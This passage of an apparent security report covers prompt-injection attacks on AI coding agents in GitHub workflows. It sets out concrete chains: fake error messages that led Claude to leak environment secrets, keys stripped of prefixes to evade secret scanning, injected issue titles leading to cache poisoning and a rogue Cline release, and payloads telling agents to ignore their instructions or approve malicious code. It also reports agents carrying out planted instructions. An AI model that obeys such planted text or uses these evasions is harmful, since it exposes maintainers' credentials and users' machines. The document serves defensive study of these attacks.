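| Claude Code Security Review | A new pull request | A workflow that supplies secrets to pull requests from forks, for example through pull_request_target | Anthropic API key, GITHUB_TOKEN |
| Gemini CLI Action | A new issue or comment | A workflow that accepts issues or comments from people outside the project | Gemini API key |
| Copilot Agent | A project member assigning an issue | A member who assigns the attacker's issue, and a pull request that the attacker can read | GITHUB_TOKEN and three others |

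The need for such a workflow limits the Claude attack considerably because GitHub withholds secrets from forks by default, as *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* also points out. Someone with write access could carry out the attack under the ordinary pull_request trigger, but that person can already change the project's code. GitHub's new default block on pull_request_target limits the attack further.

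The Gemini attack did not need such an unusual trigger, because workflows that respond to issues and comments already run with the project's secrets. A maintainer who lets an agent answer questions from strangers also exposes it to any instructions they write, unless the workflow checks who wrote the text.

Guan contrasts these attacks with earlier indirect injection, where the attacker plants a payload and waits for a victim to ask about it. The sender of an email like EchoLeak's, for example, had to wait for an employee to ask a suitable question. The contrast holds for the Claude and Gemini attacks, because the attacker can start the agent. The attacker also learns the outcome within minutes and can try again with different wording, as the researchers did in the comments to Gemini.

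### An app that passed as a trusted user

Anthropic's more general product, Claude Code GitHub Actions, did check who triggered it. It allowed only people with write access to do so, because by default it could change a project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a way around this check. RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, published it on June 1, after Anthropic had fixed the flaws it describes.

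The check made an exception for GitHub Apps, programs that act on GitHub under their own names. It passed any account whose name marked it as an app, whatever the account's permissions. The exception relied on the project's administrators having installed the app, but anyone can create an app, install it on their own repository, and use it to open an issue in any public project.

The product had two modes. In tag mode, Claude responded when someone mentioned it in an issue or pull request. In agent mode, the workflow file supplied the task. Only tag mode checked that a person had started the run, so a stranger's app could start a run in agent mode.

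RyotaK used Anthropic's own workflow for sorting issues in the Claude Code repository as an example. That workflow told Claude to fetch the new issue and gave it a tool for updating issues. The attacker's issue contained a fake error message, as if the fetch had failed, along with commands for trying again. Claude ran the commands to recover from the error. Claude Code let certain commands that read files run without approval, and one of them could open the special file containing the environment variables. Claude then wrote the contents into the issue, where the attacker could read them.

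The most useful items in that file were the credentials a workflow uses to prove its identity. GitHub can issue a signed statement that a particular workflow is running in a particular repository. Claude Code GitHub Actions exchanges this statement with Anthropic's server for a token that can write to the repository. An attacker who steals the credentials for requesting the statement can make the same exchange and get the same token.

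Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the repository that contains Claude Code GitHub Actions. An attacker could have changed the product's code there, and other projects would then have run the altered version. RyotaK shows a test commit made through the flaw. The spread to other projects is inferred from how they load the product. The inference is sound, although a project that had fixed its workflow to an exact commit would not have received the change automatically.

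RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by making agent mode check for a person too.

### A risky setting in the official example

While studying the permission check, RyotaK noticed that some projects had turned it off. The allowed_non_write_users setting lets people without write access start the agent, and entering an asterisk there allows anyone to start it. Anthropic warned in its documentation that the setting was risky and advised using it only for workflows with very few permissions, such as labelling issues. But Anthropic's own example of such a workflow used the asterisk, and many projects copied the example.

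RyotaK argues that even the recommended use was unsafe. The workflow still needs an Anthropic API key, and permission to label issues includes permission to edit them. By default, the product also posted a summary of each run on a public page. An outsider could open an issue that tricked Claude into including the GITHUB_TOKEN in the summary.

That token could edit issues but not code. RyotaK found a way to use it with the product's default workflow, which responds when a trusted user mentions Claude. The attacker waits for a trusted user to open an issue that mentions Claude, then edits the issue before Claude reads it. Claude then processes the attacker's text in a run the trusted user started, which can obtain the more powerful token. The timing would be difficult, because the stolen token expires with its job and Anthropic's sorting step had a five-minute limit. An attacker could open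 new issues to get fresh tokens, but would still need a valid one when a trusted user opened an issue that mentioned Claude.

Anthropic fixed these flaws in several rounds between February and April, while RyotaK reported ways around some of the fixes. The company turned off the public summary, made the product ignore issues and comments edited after the run began, and removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude starts. It also restricted a GitHub command for viewing issues, which accepted a web address in place of an issue number and could send data to an outside server. RyotaK lists version 1.0.94 as the fixed release.

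In February, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration in the workflow of Cline, another coding agent. RyotaK, who says they reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands, advises against letting outsiders start it even in a workflow with no obvious way to steal data. Anthropic now requires maintainers who let anyone start Claude Code to set a second option acknowledging the security impact.

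Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes a later flaw in version 1.0.185 that affected the rule about edited text. Anthropic scored it 7.5 out of 10. The agent could start when a maintainer labelled an issue. The product checked that the person who applied the label had write access, and it was supposed to ignore comments written after the label was applied. But CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* explains that the cutoff could shift to a later event by someone else. A person with the triage role, who can manage issues but not change code, could therefore get a new comment into a run with write access. Fewer people could exploit this flaw than the earlier one, because a complete stranger does not have the triage role.

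### A file reader outside the sandbox

Anthropic protected shell commands by removing secrets from the programs that Claude starts, but Microsoft (2026) found that Claude's tool for reading files did not have the same protection.

For workflows that outsiders could start, Anthropic ran shell commands in Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox, without the sensitive environment variables. The Read tool, however, ran inside Claude Code's main program, which had the API key in its environment. Microsoft's researchers had Claude use Read to open the special file that holds the environment variables, and the file contained the key. Their laboratory workflow admitted users without write access, so the shell's protection was active, but it did not cover Read.

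Claude would probably have refused to publish a recognisable API key, and GitHub scans issues, pull requests and logs for known types of secret. The payload avoided both obstacles by describing the task as a compliance review and telling Claude to leave off the first few characters of the key, which identify it as Anthropic's. Without them, GitHub's scanner did not recognise the key, and the attacker could easily put them back.

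Secret scanning works best against accidents. A developer who commits a key by mistake has no reason to disguise it, so the scanner can find it by its usual form. But a language model can rewrite a key in any way an attacker asks. GitHub could make its scanner decode common formats or recognise incomplete keys, but an attacker could choose another alteration. The scanner also does not always recognise a key in time, since the Claude and Gemini agents in Guan's demonstrations posted theirs undisguised in public comments.

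According to Microsoft, Claude could then send the altered key out of the runner in a web request, post it in a comment or, with one logging option turned on, print it in the public log. The attacker could choose a method in advance, because a public project's workflow file shows which tools the agent has.

Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in Claude Code 2.1.128, which blocks reads of several sensitive system files. Like the block on a single command in Claude Code Security Review, this fix closes a known way to reach the key but leaves the key in the program's environment. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* advises users to install both Claude Code 2.1.128 and version 1.0.94 of the GitHub product, since each fixes a different part of the problem.

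The researchers first had an AI model attack the running product without access to its code, and it found nothing useful in an hour. They found the flaw by giving the model the code, directing its work and testing variations of its findings. Much of the code for Claude Code GitHub Actions is public, so attackers could do the same.

Microsoft began this research after seeing attempted injections in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. One was in an HTML comment inside an issue. Another was in a fork of a major open-source documentation project, where a workflow let an agent search and read files and open pull requests for anyone who posted an issue. The attacker disguised the issue as a request for a diagnostic feature and gave the agent step-by-step instructions on which page to find and what to add to it. The agent added an invisible image tag that would have run the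 attacker's code in visitors' browsers and stolen their login sessions.

Someone would still have had to merge that change and publish the page. Microsoft believes the person, whose identity is unknown, was using the fork to test payloads before disclosing or exploiting them, so this was an experiment and not an attack on the main project. It still shows an agent following planted instructions outside a security company's laboratory.

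### The CVEs in the August reports

In August 2026, news sites reported flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that Elad Meged of Novee Security had presented at the Black Hat security conference. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, writes that Meged had stolen secrets from the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations. Two of the flaws had June entries in the CVE system, the public register of software vulnerabilities, and the vendors had published the underlying advisories before that.

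#### Claude Code and the download counter

CVE-2026-54316 concerns WebFetch, the tool Claude Code uses to open web pages. The CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, so Claude could open any page there without asking the user, even when the user had restricted its tools. Hugging Face counts each request for certain files as a download. An attacker could publish files there and have Claude request some of them, so that the download counts revealed private data.

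The attacker could receive the data without running a server or seeing any request. CamoLeak and ZombieAgent also sent data through which addresses were requested, but their attackers needed a server to record the requests.

Wiz dates Anthropic's advisory to June 13, and the CVE Program published its record on June 23. GitLab's *Claude Code* (2026) reproduces the advisory, in which Anthropic thanks Novee for reporting the flaw. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163. The CVE record lists the severity as 6.0 out of 10, with a high risk to confidentiality and none to data integrity.

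That rating does not match some of the August coverage. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* lists the CVE as part of Anthropic's response to prompt injection that led to remote code execution and credential theft, but the CVE describes only data exfiltration. Anthropic released several patches after Novee's research, so the code execution was probably a separate flaw.

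#### Gemini CLI and the trusted folder

CVE-2026-12537 has the maximum severity score of 10. Google published its advisory on April 24, nine days after Guan's article, and OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces it. The advisory describes two flaws in Gemini CLI, the program that the Gemini action runs.

When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, as it does in a workflow, it trusted the folder it ran in and loaded settings and environment variables from it. If that folder contained a stranger's pull request, a settings file in the pull request could make the runner execute commands. SecurityWeek notes that this attack involved no prompt injection and no decision by the model. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) adds that the commands ran before the sandbox started, so the sandbox could not stop them.

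The other flaw did depend on prompt injection. Gemini CLI has a mode called "yolo", in which it acts without asking for approval. Maintainers could list the shell commands they wanted to permit, but in this mode the program ignored which commands were listed, so a project that allowed one harmless command allowed all of them. An attacker could exploit this flaw by putting a payload in an issue, but could not exploit the first flaw that way, because an issue alone does not place a settings file in the folder.

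The CVE record describes only the folder flaw, although it links to the advisory that covers both. The CVE's score of 10 is for an attack that did not involve the model, so it is poor evidence of how severe prompt injection in Gemini CLI was. Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1. Projects pinned to an older version had to update it themselves, and everyone using the action had to check whether their workflows handled untrusted material.

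The CVE records include assessments by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed exploitation as "none" for both flaws when they appeared in June.

### The dispute over advisories

Guan's findings received no CVEs. VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* reports that all three vendors paid for the findings but published no advisories. Anthropic paid $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500. According to trackr.live, the flaws that RyotaK and Microsoft found in Claude Code's GitHub product received no CVEs either.

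Anthropic replied to Guan that Claude Code Security Review "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Daily AI Bites quotes a warning added to the documentation to use the tool only on trusted pull requests, which implies that a maintainer who runs it on strangers' changes has misconfigured it.

GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue without significant risk, and said it could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with the part of Copilot's code that filters environment variables, as evidence that GitHub had meant to prevent such leaks. GitHub reopened the report, called the problem "a previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

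The vendors can reasonably argue that CVEs are a poor fit for some of these problems. A CVE normally identifies the versions that have a flaw and a version that fixes it, and no update makes a language model immune to planted instructions. But the demonstrations also depended on ordinary defects that an update could fix, such as starting Claude with an unrestricted shell or leaving credentials where Copilot's shell could read them.

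Anthropic's warning also reaches fewer people than an advisory would. Someone who installed the action months earlier has little reason to reread its documentation, while many companies use tools that check their software against vulnerability databases and alert them to matches. Restricting the action to trusted pull requests makes it much less useful, because it can't then review strangers' changes.

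Severity does not explain which flaws received a CVE. Anthropic scored the Claude Code Security Review flaw at 9.4, but it received no CVE. The Hugging Face flaw, which also required an attacker to inject text, scored 6.0 and received one. It may have received a CVE because it bypassed a restriction that Anthropic had promised Claude Code would enforce, whereas Anthropic had never promised that its review action would resist injection. RyotaK's findings do not fit that explanation, because the app exception bypassed a documented permission check. Anthropic scored those findings at 7.8 and paid $4,800 for them, including a bonus, but they received no CVE.

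## Clinejection and hackerbot-claw: attacks on live projects in February 2026

Researchers stole keys from Anthropic's, Google's and GitHub's agents as demonstrations. In early 2026, outsiders planted instructions for agents in live open-source projects without the maintainers' consent. One of these attacks led to an unauthorised release of Cline, a popular coding assistant, on February 17. It probably ran through an agent that sorted new issues for the project. Later that month, an automated account called hackerbot-claw attacked projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and others. Most of its attacks used no prompt injection, and the agents it tried to manipulate refused.

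### PromptPwnd, the warning from December 2025

The security company Aikido had already warned about such workflows. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes workflows that copy a stranger's text into an agent's prompt and also give the agent credentials and a tool that can publish or change something. BeyondMachines passed on the warning in its own *PromptPwnd* advisory on December 6, 2025.

Aikido's main example was the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, where a workflow used Gemini to sort new issues. The agent could run only four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. The researchers wrote an issue about a broken login button and added text disguised as further project instructions. Gemini followed those instructions and edited the issue to include its own API key and the GITHUB_TOKEN. Aikido ran this test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials.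 Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

As a standard precaution against command injection, Google's developers had the workflow store the issue's title and body in environment variables, so the shell could not run them as commands. Daelman points out that this doesn't help against prompt injection, because the model still reads the text.

Aikido calls its work the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise such workflows. It attacked a real workflow, but in a test environment. Aikido also says that at least five Fortune 500 companies, which it does not name, had the same weakness.

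Daelman singled out the setting that lets people without write access start Anthropic's Claude Code action. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start a workflow with this setting could almost always make it leak a privileged token, even if Claude fetched the attacker's text itself instead of receiving it in the prompt. Fifteen days after the BeyondMachines advisory, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that used the setting.

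### From an issue title to the publishing credentials

Cline is a code-editor extension with more than five million installs. It also has a command-line version, which developers install from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On December 21, 2025, the maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

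In *Clinejection* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan explains how an outsider could have used this access to publish a malicious version of Cline. Khan found that the workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt. He wrote a title that looked like an error message and included an instruction for Claude to install a helper package before continuing with the issue.

The package's address appeared to belong to Cline's project. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub makes a commit in someone's fork reachable through the original project's address, so a stranger's code can look like the project's own. The package contained a script that npm runs automatically during installation. The installation command looked ordinary, and Claude had no chance to inspect the script before it ran.

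Khan tested this step on a copy of Cline's repository. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many.

The only secrets an attacker could reach directly by running code in this workflow were Cline's Anthropic API key and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could edit issues but not code. The credentials for publishing Cline were in a different workflow, which released a test version every night. Khan's route from the first workflow to the second was the build cache.

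GitHub's cache saves workflows from downloading the same files on every run. Workflows on a project's main branch share one cache, even if some of them never use it. Each entry has a key, and Cline's nightly workflow looked up its third-party packages under a key of this form:

key = operating system + "-npm-" + hash(package-lock.json)

The hash is a short fingerprint of the file that lists the exact version of every package. That file is public, so an attacker could calculate the key. The key identifies which packages an entry should contain, but it does not verify the stored files.

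An attacker could not overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage workflow had no permission to delete one. But GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a project's cache exceeds 10 GB. It used to do this once every 24 hours, but from November 20, 2025 it did so immediately. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to remove the genuine entries, and store altered packages under the same keys, all within a few minutes. The nightly workflow would load the altered packages at about 2 a.m. UTC and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials.

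Those credentials also worked for Cline's regular releases. The two marketplaces that distribute the extension issue tokens per publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and regular versions. On npm, both versions shared one package and therefore one token.

Khan tested only the first step on the copy of the repository. Khan inferred the rest of the chain from Cline's public workflow files and from experience with Cacheract, a tool Khan had written to automate cache poisoning and had used successfully in other disclosures. This was good evidence that the whole chain would work, though Khan had not run it against Cline.

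### What the intruder is known to have done

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan emailed again on January 8 and February 7 and messaged Cline's chief executive on January 18, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on February 9, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

By then, someone else had tried the attack on the live project. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account called glthub-actions, with a lowercase L in place of the first i, had opened it on January 28. The issue's title was an instruction to Claude to install a package from the account's fork of Cline, and the package contained a script that would download and run a second one. About five minutes later, the account closed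 the issue and changed its title to "user error".

The attacker copied a payload that Khan had written. Khan's test copy of the repository was public, so anyone could have read the payloads there from January 2. Bargury thinks the attacker found them by watching Khan's activity on GitHub. The public test copy probably helped the attacker, but Cline could have prevented the attack by acting on the private report during the 27 days before the issue appeared.

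The published evidence falls slightly short of confirming that the issue was the point of entry, although an earlier note on the investigation, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls it confirmed. Bargury could not recover the second script, and neither Bargury's account nor Cline's post-mortem includes a record of how Claude responded to the issue. The next trace of the attack is a series of failures in Cline's nightly release workflow between January 31 and February 3. Khan recognised them as a typical sign of Cacheract and concluded that someone had poisoned the cache, probably but not certainly through the triage workflow. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the token.

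The prompt injection is still the best explanation. Poisoning that cache requires running code in a workflow on the main branch, and someone tried to do that through the January issue three days before the failures began. No account of the incident gives a different explanation.

On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for Cline's npm package and for OpenVSX, one of the two extension marketplaces. Khan forwarded this to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials. But Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, and the stolen one still worked. The company had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the stolen one.

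At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the stolen token to publish cline 2.3.0. Bargury attributes with high confidence both the January issue and this release to the owner of the glthub-actions account. The link between the two is an inference, because whoever stole the token could have given it to someone else.

Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The release came eight days after the disclosure, but the triage workflow no longer existed by then. If the thief used that workflow, the token was stolen before February 9 and used only afterwards.

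### Eight hours of cline 2.3.0

The unauthorised version contained the same program as the previous release, byte for byte. The only changes were a new version number and an added command that npm ran after installation. This command installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer.

Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later, so the altered version was available for about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected was probably lower, because automated build systems also download packages. Cline found no unauthorised releases of its editor extensions, which have far more users.

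Accounts differ on how dangerous the OpenClaw installation was. Likhith describes it as a persistent backdoor because OpenClaw can run a background service with broad access to the computer, and also cites a critical flaw in older versions. But the command installed the latest version, which should already have included the fix. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), considered the impact low because the installation did not start the background service. Plate's assessment of the actual attack is more convincing, but the same token would have let its holder publish malware that ran as soon as a developer installed the update.

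Likhith's employer, the security company StepSecurity, detected the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline's automated workflow had published earlier releases with a signed record of their origin, while this one came from an ordinary npm account and had no such record. The missing record made the release look suspicious but did not block it, because npm still accepted the old token. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens, removed the triage workflow, and stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials.

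### hackerbot-claw and ordinary workflow exploits

The GitHub account hackerbot-claw appeared on February 20, 2026 and described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that the account was active in nine repositories between February 27 and March 2, opening 16 pull requests and two issues and writing eight comments. All three authors work for Datadog, a monitoring software company that was one of the targets.

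The account was probably less autonomous than it claimed. Cohen (2026) concludes in *Hackerbot-Claw* that a person chose the targets and made the strategic decisions while a language model wrote and submitted the attacks. In one case, 11 seconds passed between the account copying a project and uploading its first change, which suggests automation. But someone had started the account's own workflow by hand ten times, in four sessions.

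Most of the attacks exploited workflows that ran a contributor's code or put a contributor's text into a shell command. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory for the Open Source Security Foundation, does not mention prompt injection, and the attacks it describes would have worked the same way on projects that used no AI.

| Project | What the attacker supplied | Result |
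|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | A command in a branch name | Probably ran, judging by an unexplained delay, but unconfirmed |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | A command in a filename | Ran; the attacker added a harmless commit on a side branch |
| Aqua Security's Trivy | An altered build step | Ran; the attacker stole a token and took over the repository |
| awesome-go | Extra code in a quality-check program | Ran; the code sent a token with write access to the attacker |
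| Akri | A command in a version script | Ran |
| RustPython | A command in a branch name | Started, but failed because of an encoding error |

Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, gives three different totals for compromised projects, from "at least 4" to "at least 6". The total depends partly on whether one counts the Microsoft and RustPython attacks.

Trivy, a widely used security scanner, suffered the worst damage. Its workflow loaded a build step from the contributor's version of the project, despite a comment that code from pull requests never ran. The attacker stole a token that worked across Aqua Security's organisation and used it to make the repository private, delete 97 releases and publish an altered version of Trivy's editor extension.

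The attack used AI agents only in its last stage. When a developer opened a project, the altered extension tried to start five AI coding tools with their approval checks turned off. It gave them a long prompt that presented the theft of passwords and keys as a compliance investigation. Because the extension was already running on the developer's computer, it could give the tools this task directly. The attacker did not have to hide instructions in an issue or email and hope that an agent would follow them over its real task. A second version of the prompt told the tools to upload what they found to a new GitHub repository with a particular name. Cohen reports that no public repository with that name has been found.

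The intruders in the Cline and Trivy cases may have practised on the same repository. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* identifies another account that attacked Trivy on February 27, and one of Trivy's maintainers believes the same person controlled both this account and hackerbot-claw. In January, the account identified by BoostSecurity had tested a similar technique on a public New Relic repository that seems to have been a training exercise. Bargury found glthub-actions attacking the same repository that week. This is weak evidence of a connection, because several apparently unrelated accounts tried the exercise.

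### Two issues aimed at Datadog's triage agent

The attacker also tried prompt injection on Datadog. On February 27, less than two hours after running a command through the filename, hackerbot-claw opened two issues in datadog-agent, the repository for the company's main monitoring program. A workflow there used Claude to choose a team for each new issue and write a short explanation for the team's Slack channel.

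The first issue looked like a feature request, but it was meant to make Claude add a "reviewed by hackerbot-claw" label to every open issue in the project and put a story about the account in the Slack message. The second, posted about 14 minutes later, looked like a bug report. It contained a request for another story and for a new line in the file that lists who is responsible for reviewing changes. The line named an account that didn't exist, so it would not have given the attacker any power.

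In both payloads, the attacker told Claude to ignore its earlier instructions and presented the request as part of a security test. The first also mentioned specific parts of Datadog's prompt, including a warning to treat the issue as plain text. The attacker had evidently studied the workflow and written that payload to override its defences.

Claude refused both times. In the first run, it called the issue a malicious attempt to manipulate it and said it would triage it properly instead. In the second, it reported that it had ignored an attempted prompt injection, as its instructions required.

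Hamsen and colleagues say that a successful injection could not have exposed sensitive secrets, opened a pull request or changed the project's code. They do not say whether Claude could have added the labels or sent the story to Slack, as requested in the first issue, so the limits they describe may not have prevented these less harmful actions.

The filename attack on Datadog that morning succeeded. The workflow's token had write access to the scanner's repository, and the attacker used it to push a new branch. Datadog's organisation-wide rules prevented the attacker from changing the main branch or the tags that mark releases, and from having the workflow approve a pull request. Datadog's AI system for detecting malicious changes had raised an alert within a minute of the first pull request, but the vulnerable workflow had already started. The company merged a fix about 11 hours later.

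### A replaced instruction file

On February 28, hackerbot-claw tried to use CLAUDE.md to manipulate a code-review agent in the ambient-code/platform project. Maintainers use this file to give Claude Code standing instructions, such as how to run the project's tests, and Claude Code treats the file as trusted guidance.

The project's review workflow used the pull_request_target trigger and copied the contributor's version of the project, including its CLAUDE.md, onto the runner. The workflow then had Claude read that file as the project's master instructions, so anyone who opened a pull request could rewrite some of the reviewer's instructions.

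The attacker replaced 109 lines of project documentation with a friendly request for Claude to add a message to the project's README file, commit and upload the change, and post a comment saying that the pull request was approved and ready to merge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began its review by warning that the file contained a prompt injection attack and stating that it had not followed the instructions.

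Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with a pull request that disguised similar instructions as the project's normal review policy. Claude again posted a warning and recommended against merging. Sharma found in the public summary of the run that Claude had identified the CLAUDE.md in its context as the version from the pull request under review. Claude therefore had reason to doubt that the maintainers had written it. The second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

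Any GitHub user could start the workflow, and its token could change the project's code. However, Claude could run only four GitHub commands, which let it view a pull request, read its edits, comment on it and list issues. It had no tool for editing or uploading files, so it could not have changed the README even if the attack had fooled it.

It could still have posted the false approval, because commenting was part of its job. GitHub does not count an ordinary comment as a formal approval, so the comment alone would not have met a rule requiring one. But a maintainer who trusted the reviewer might have read the comment and merged the pull request. The malicious CLAUDE.md would then have become part of the project, and Claude would have loaded it in later sessions, including sessions with more tools on developers' computers.

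Another type of project file could do damage even if the model followed no injected instructions. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code action involving .mcp.json, a file that lists extra tool servers for Claude to use. The action loaded this file from a contributor's pull request and enabled every server in it, which let an attacker run code on the runner and steal its secrets. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.74 by restoring the file and the .claude folder from the project's own branch before Claude starts. The record does not mention CLAUDE.md, so a workflow that loads a contributor's copy may still depend on the model to detect malicious instructions in it.

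### How much the refusals prove

Claude detected the attempts, stopped them before any harm occurred, and warned the maintainers. Sharma writes that this detection was the only defence that held during the campaign, but Datadog's rules limited the damage from an attack that had already succeeded, and ambient-code's tool restrictions would have blocked the commit.

The refusals show that these models could recognise some injections in live workflows, outside researchers' tests, and that an attacker's text can reach a model through a trusted file and still fail. But there were only four attempts, in two projects. If each attempt independently had the same probability p of succeeding, the chance of four refusals would be (1 − p)⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 53%. Four refusals alone therefore cannot rule out an agent that fails half the time. The real uncertainty is greater because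 one attacker wrote all four payloads.

Larger tests suggest a much lower but nonzero failure rate. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 0.24% per attempt, and four refusals in a row would be almost certain. The model would still be a poor sole defence for a public project, where an attacker can keep opening issues. Datadog counted more than 10,000 public workflows using the Claude Code action, so an attacker could also spread attempts across many projects.

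The wording of the payloads probably mattered too. hackerbot-claw told Datadog's agent to discard its instructions and repeatedly mentioned its own name. Even the more subtle CLAUDE.md asked a reviewer to commit changes, which a review policy wouldn't normally require. Khan's title asked Claude to install a missing tool, a normal step in software work, and Claude Opus 4.5 complied every time. The models, prompts and available tools differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the refusals are weak evidence of how models would handle payloads that resemble routine troubleshooting.

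Public records may also make agents look more resistant than they are. Claude announced its refusals in comments and logs, where anyone could find them. An agent that follows a payload may not announce it, and the attacker has a reason to remove the evidence, as the owner of glthub-actions did by renaming the issue. Microsoft observed injection attempts in public repositories that used agents, but those observations do not show how often the attempts succeed.

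Datadog recommends designing the workflow so that an agent that follows injected instructions can do little damage. In its sample workflow for labelling pull requests, Claude can read one file containing the title and write its answer to another. A separate step checks that the answer is one of three permitted labels, and only the step after that receives the token needed to apply the label. An injection in the title could still cause a wrong label, but Claude would have no shell to install a package or poison a cache. The sample uses the ordinary pull_request trigger, so it would not label a stranger's pull request from a fork. A maintainer who changed the trigger to include strangers would be relying on the other restrictions.

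## Attempts to make AI reviewers pass malicious code

A code-review agent that has no shell or credentials and can only write comments can still call a malicious change safe, overlook it, or report it as a minor problem. An attacker who wants that result doesn't need a way to exfiltrate data, because the harm happens when the project merges the change and people run it.

The most direct method is an explicit instruction to approve the change, like the one in the replaced instruction file that Claude refused to follow in February 2026. An attacker can instead mislead the reviewer into approving the change without being told to, by presenting it in the description or a code comment as a bug fix, a tidy-up or a security improvement. The attacker can also pose as someone the project trusts, or put the harmful part in a file that the reviewer doesn't open.

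Framing and false names, like the forged email threads in Forcepoint's tests, often fall outside the definition of prompt injection because the text contains false claims but no instructions for the model.

### Telling the model that the code is safe

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave six models 247 source files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed such flaws. They ran every file with a neutral prompt and again with several altered ones. In the most reassuring prompt, they told the model that the code was free of the vulnerability in question. The table shows the share of files each model flagged.

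| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files, told the code is safe | Fixed files, neutral prompt | Fixed files, told the code is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
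| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini's detections fell from 240 files to 9. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 7 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The neutral figures overstate how well the models detected vulnerabilities. Most models flagged nearly as many fixed files as vulnerable ones. The researchers compared the models' explanations with the real flaws and found that 46% to 71% of detections, depending on the model, named an unrelated problem. About a quarter of the alerts they checked on fixed files pointed to real bugs of another kind. The reassurance thus mostly made the models raise fewer alarms of any kind. Having fewer alarms still helps an attacker, because even an alarm raised for the wrong reason can make a maintainer look at the code.

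The reassurance was in the prompt, which the project writes, so a contributor would have to put the same idea into a title, description or comment. Cloudflare, which runs customers' scripts on its servers, examined comments in 100 malicious or abusive scripts. According to *Cloudflare finds AI code review can be fooled*, comments that called the code routine or legitimate could make AI reviewers less likely to judge it malicious.

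### A trusted author, or an approval that never happened

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), Shahriar, Cai and colleagues kept the code fixed and changed a sentence or two around it. They tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code, each paired with a harmless counterpart. They also used 2,212 vulnerable pieces of Java and Python code.

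One test changed only who the prompt said had written the code. Llama 3.3 detected 46 percentage points more of the C and C++ vulnerabilities when the prompt attributed them to a first-time contributor with a poor record than when it named a long-time contributor. Detection rates for the three commercial models changed by less than 5 points, and GPT 5.2 detected slightly more when the prompt named a security expert as the author. Shahriar and colleagues argue that Claude's small average change combines two opposing effects, because naming the expert made it miss 12 vulnerabilities and find 15 others. Those changes could also be ordinary variation between runs, since the difference was not statistically significant.

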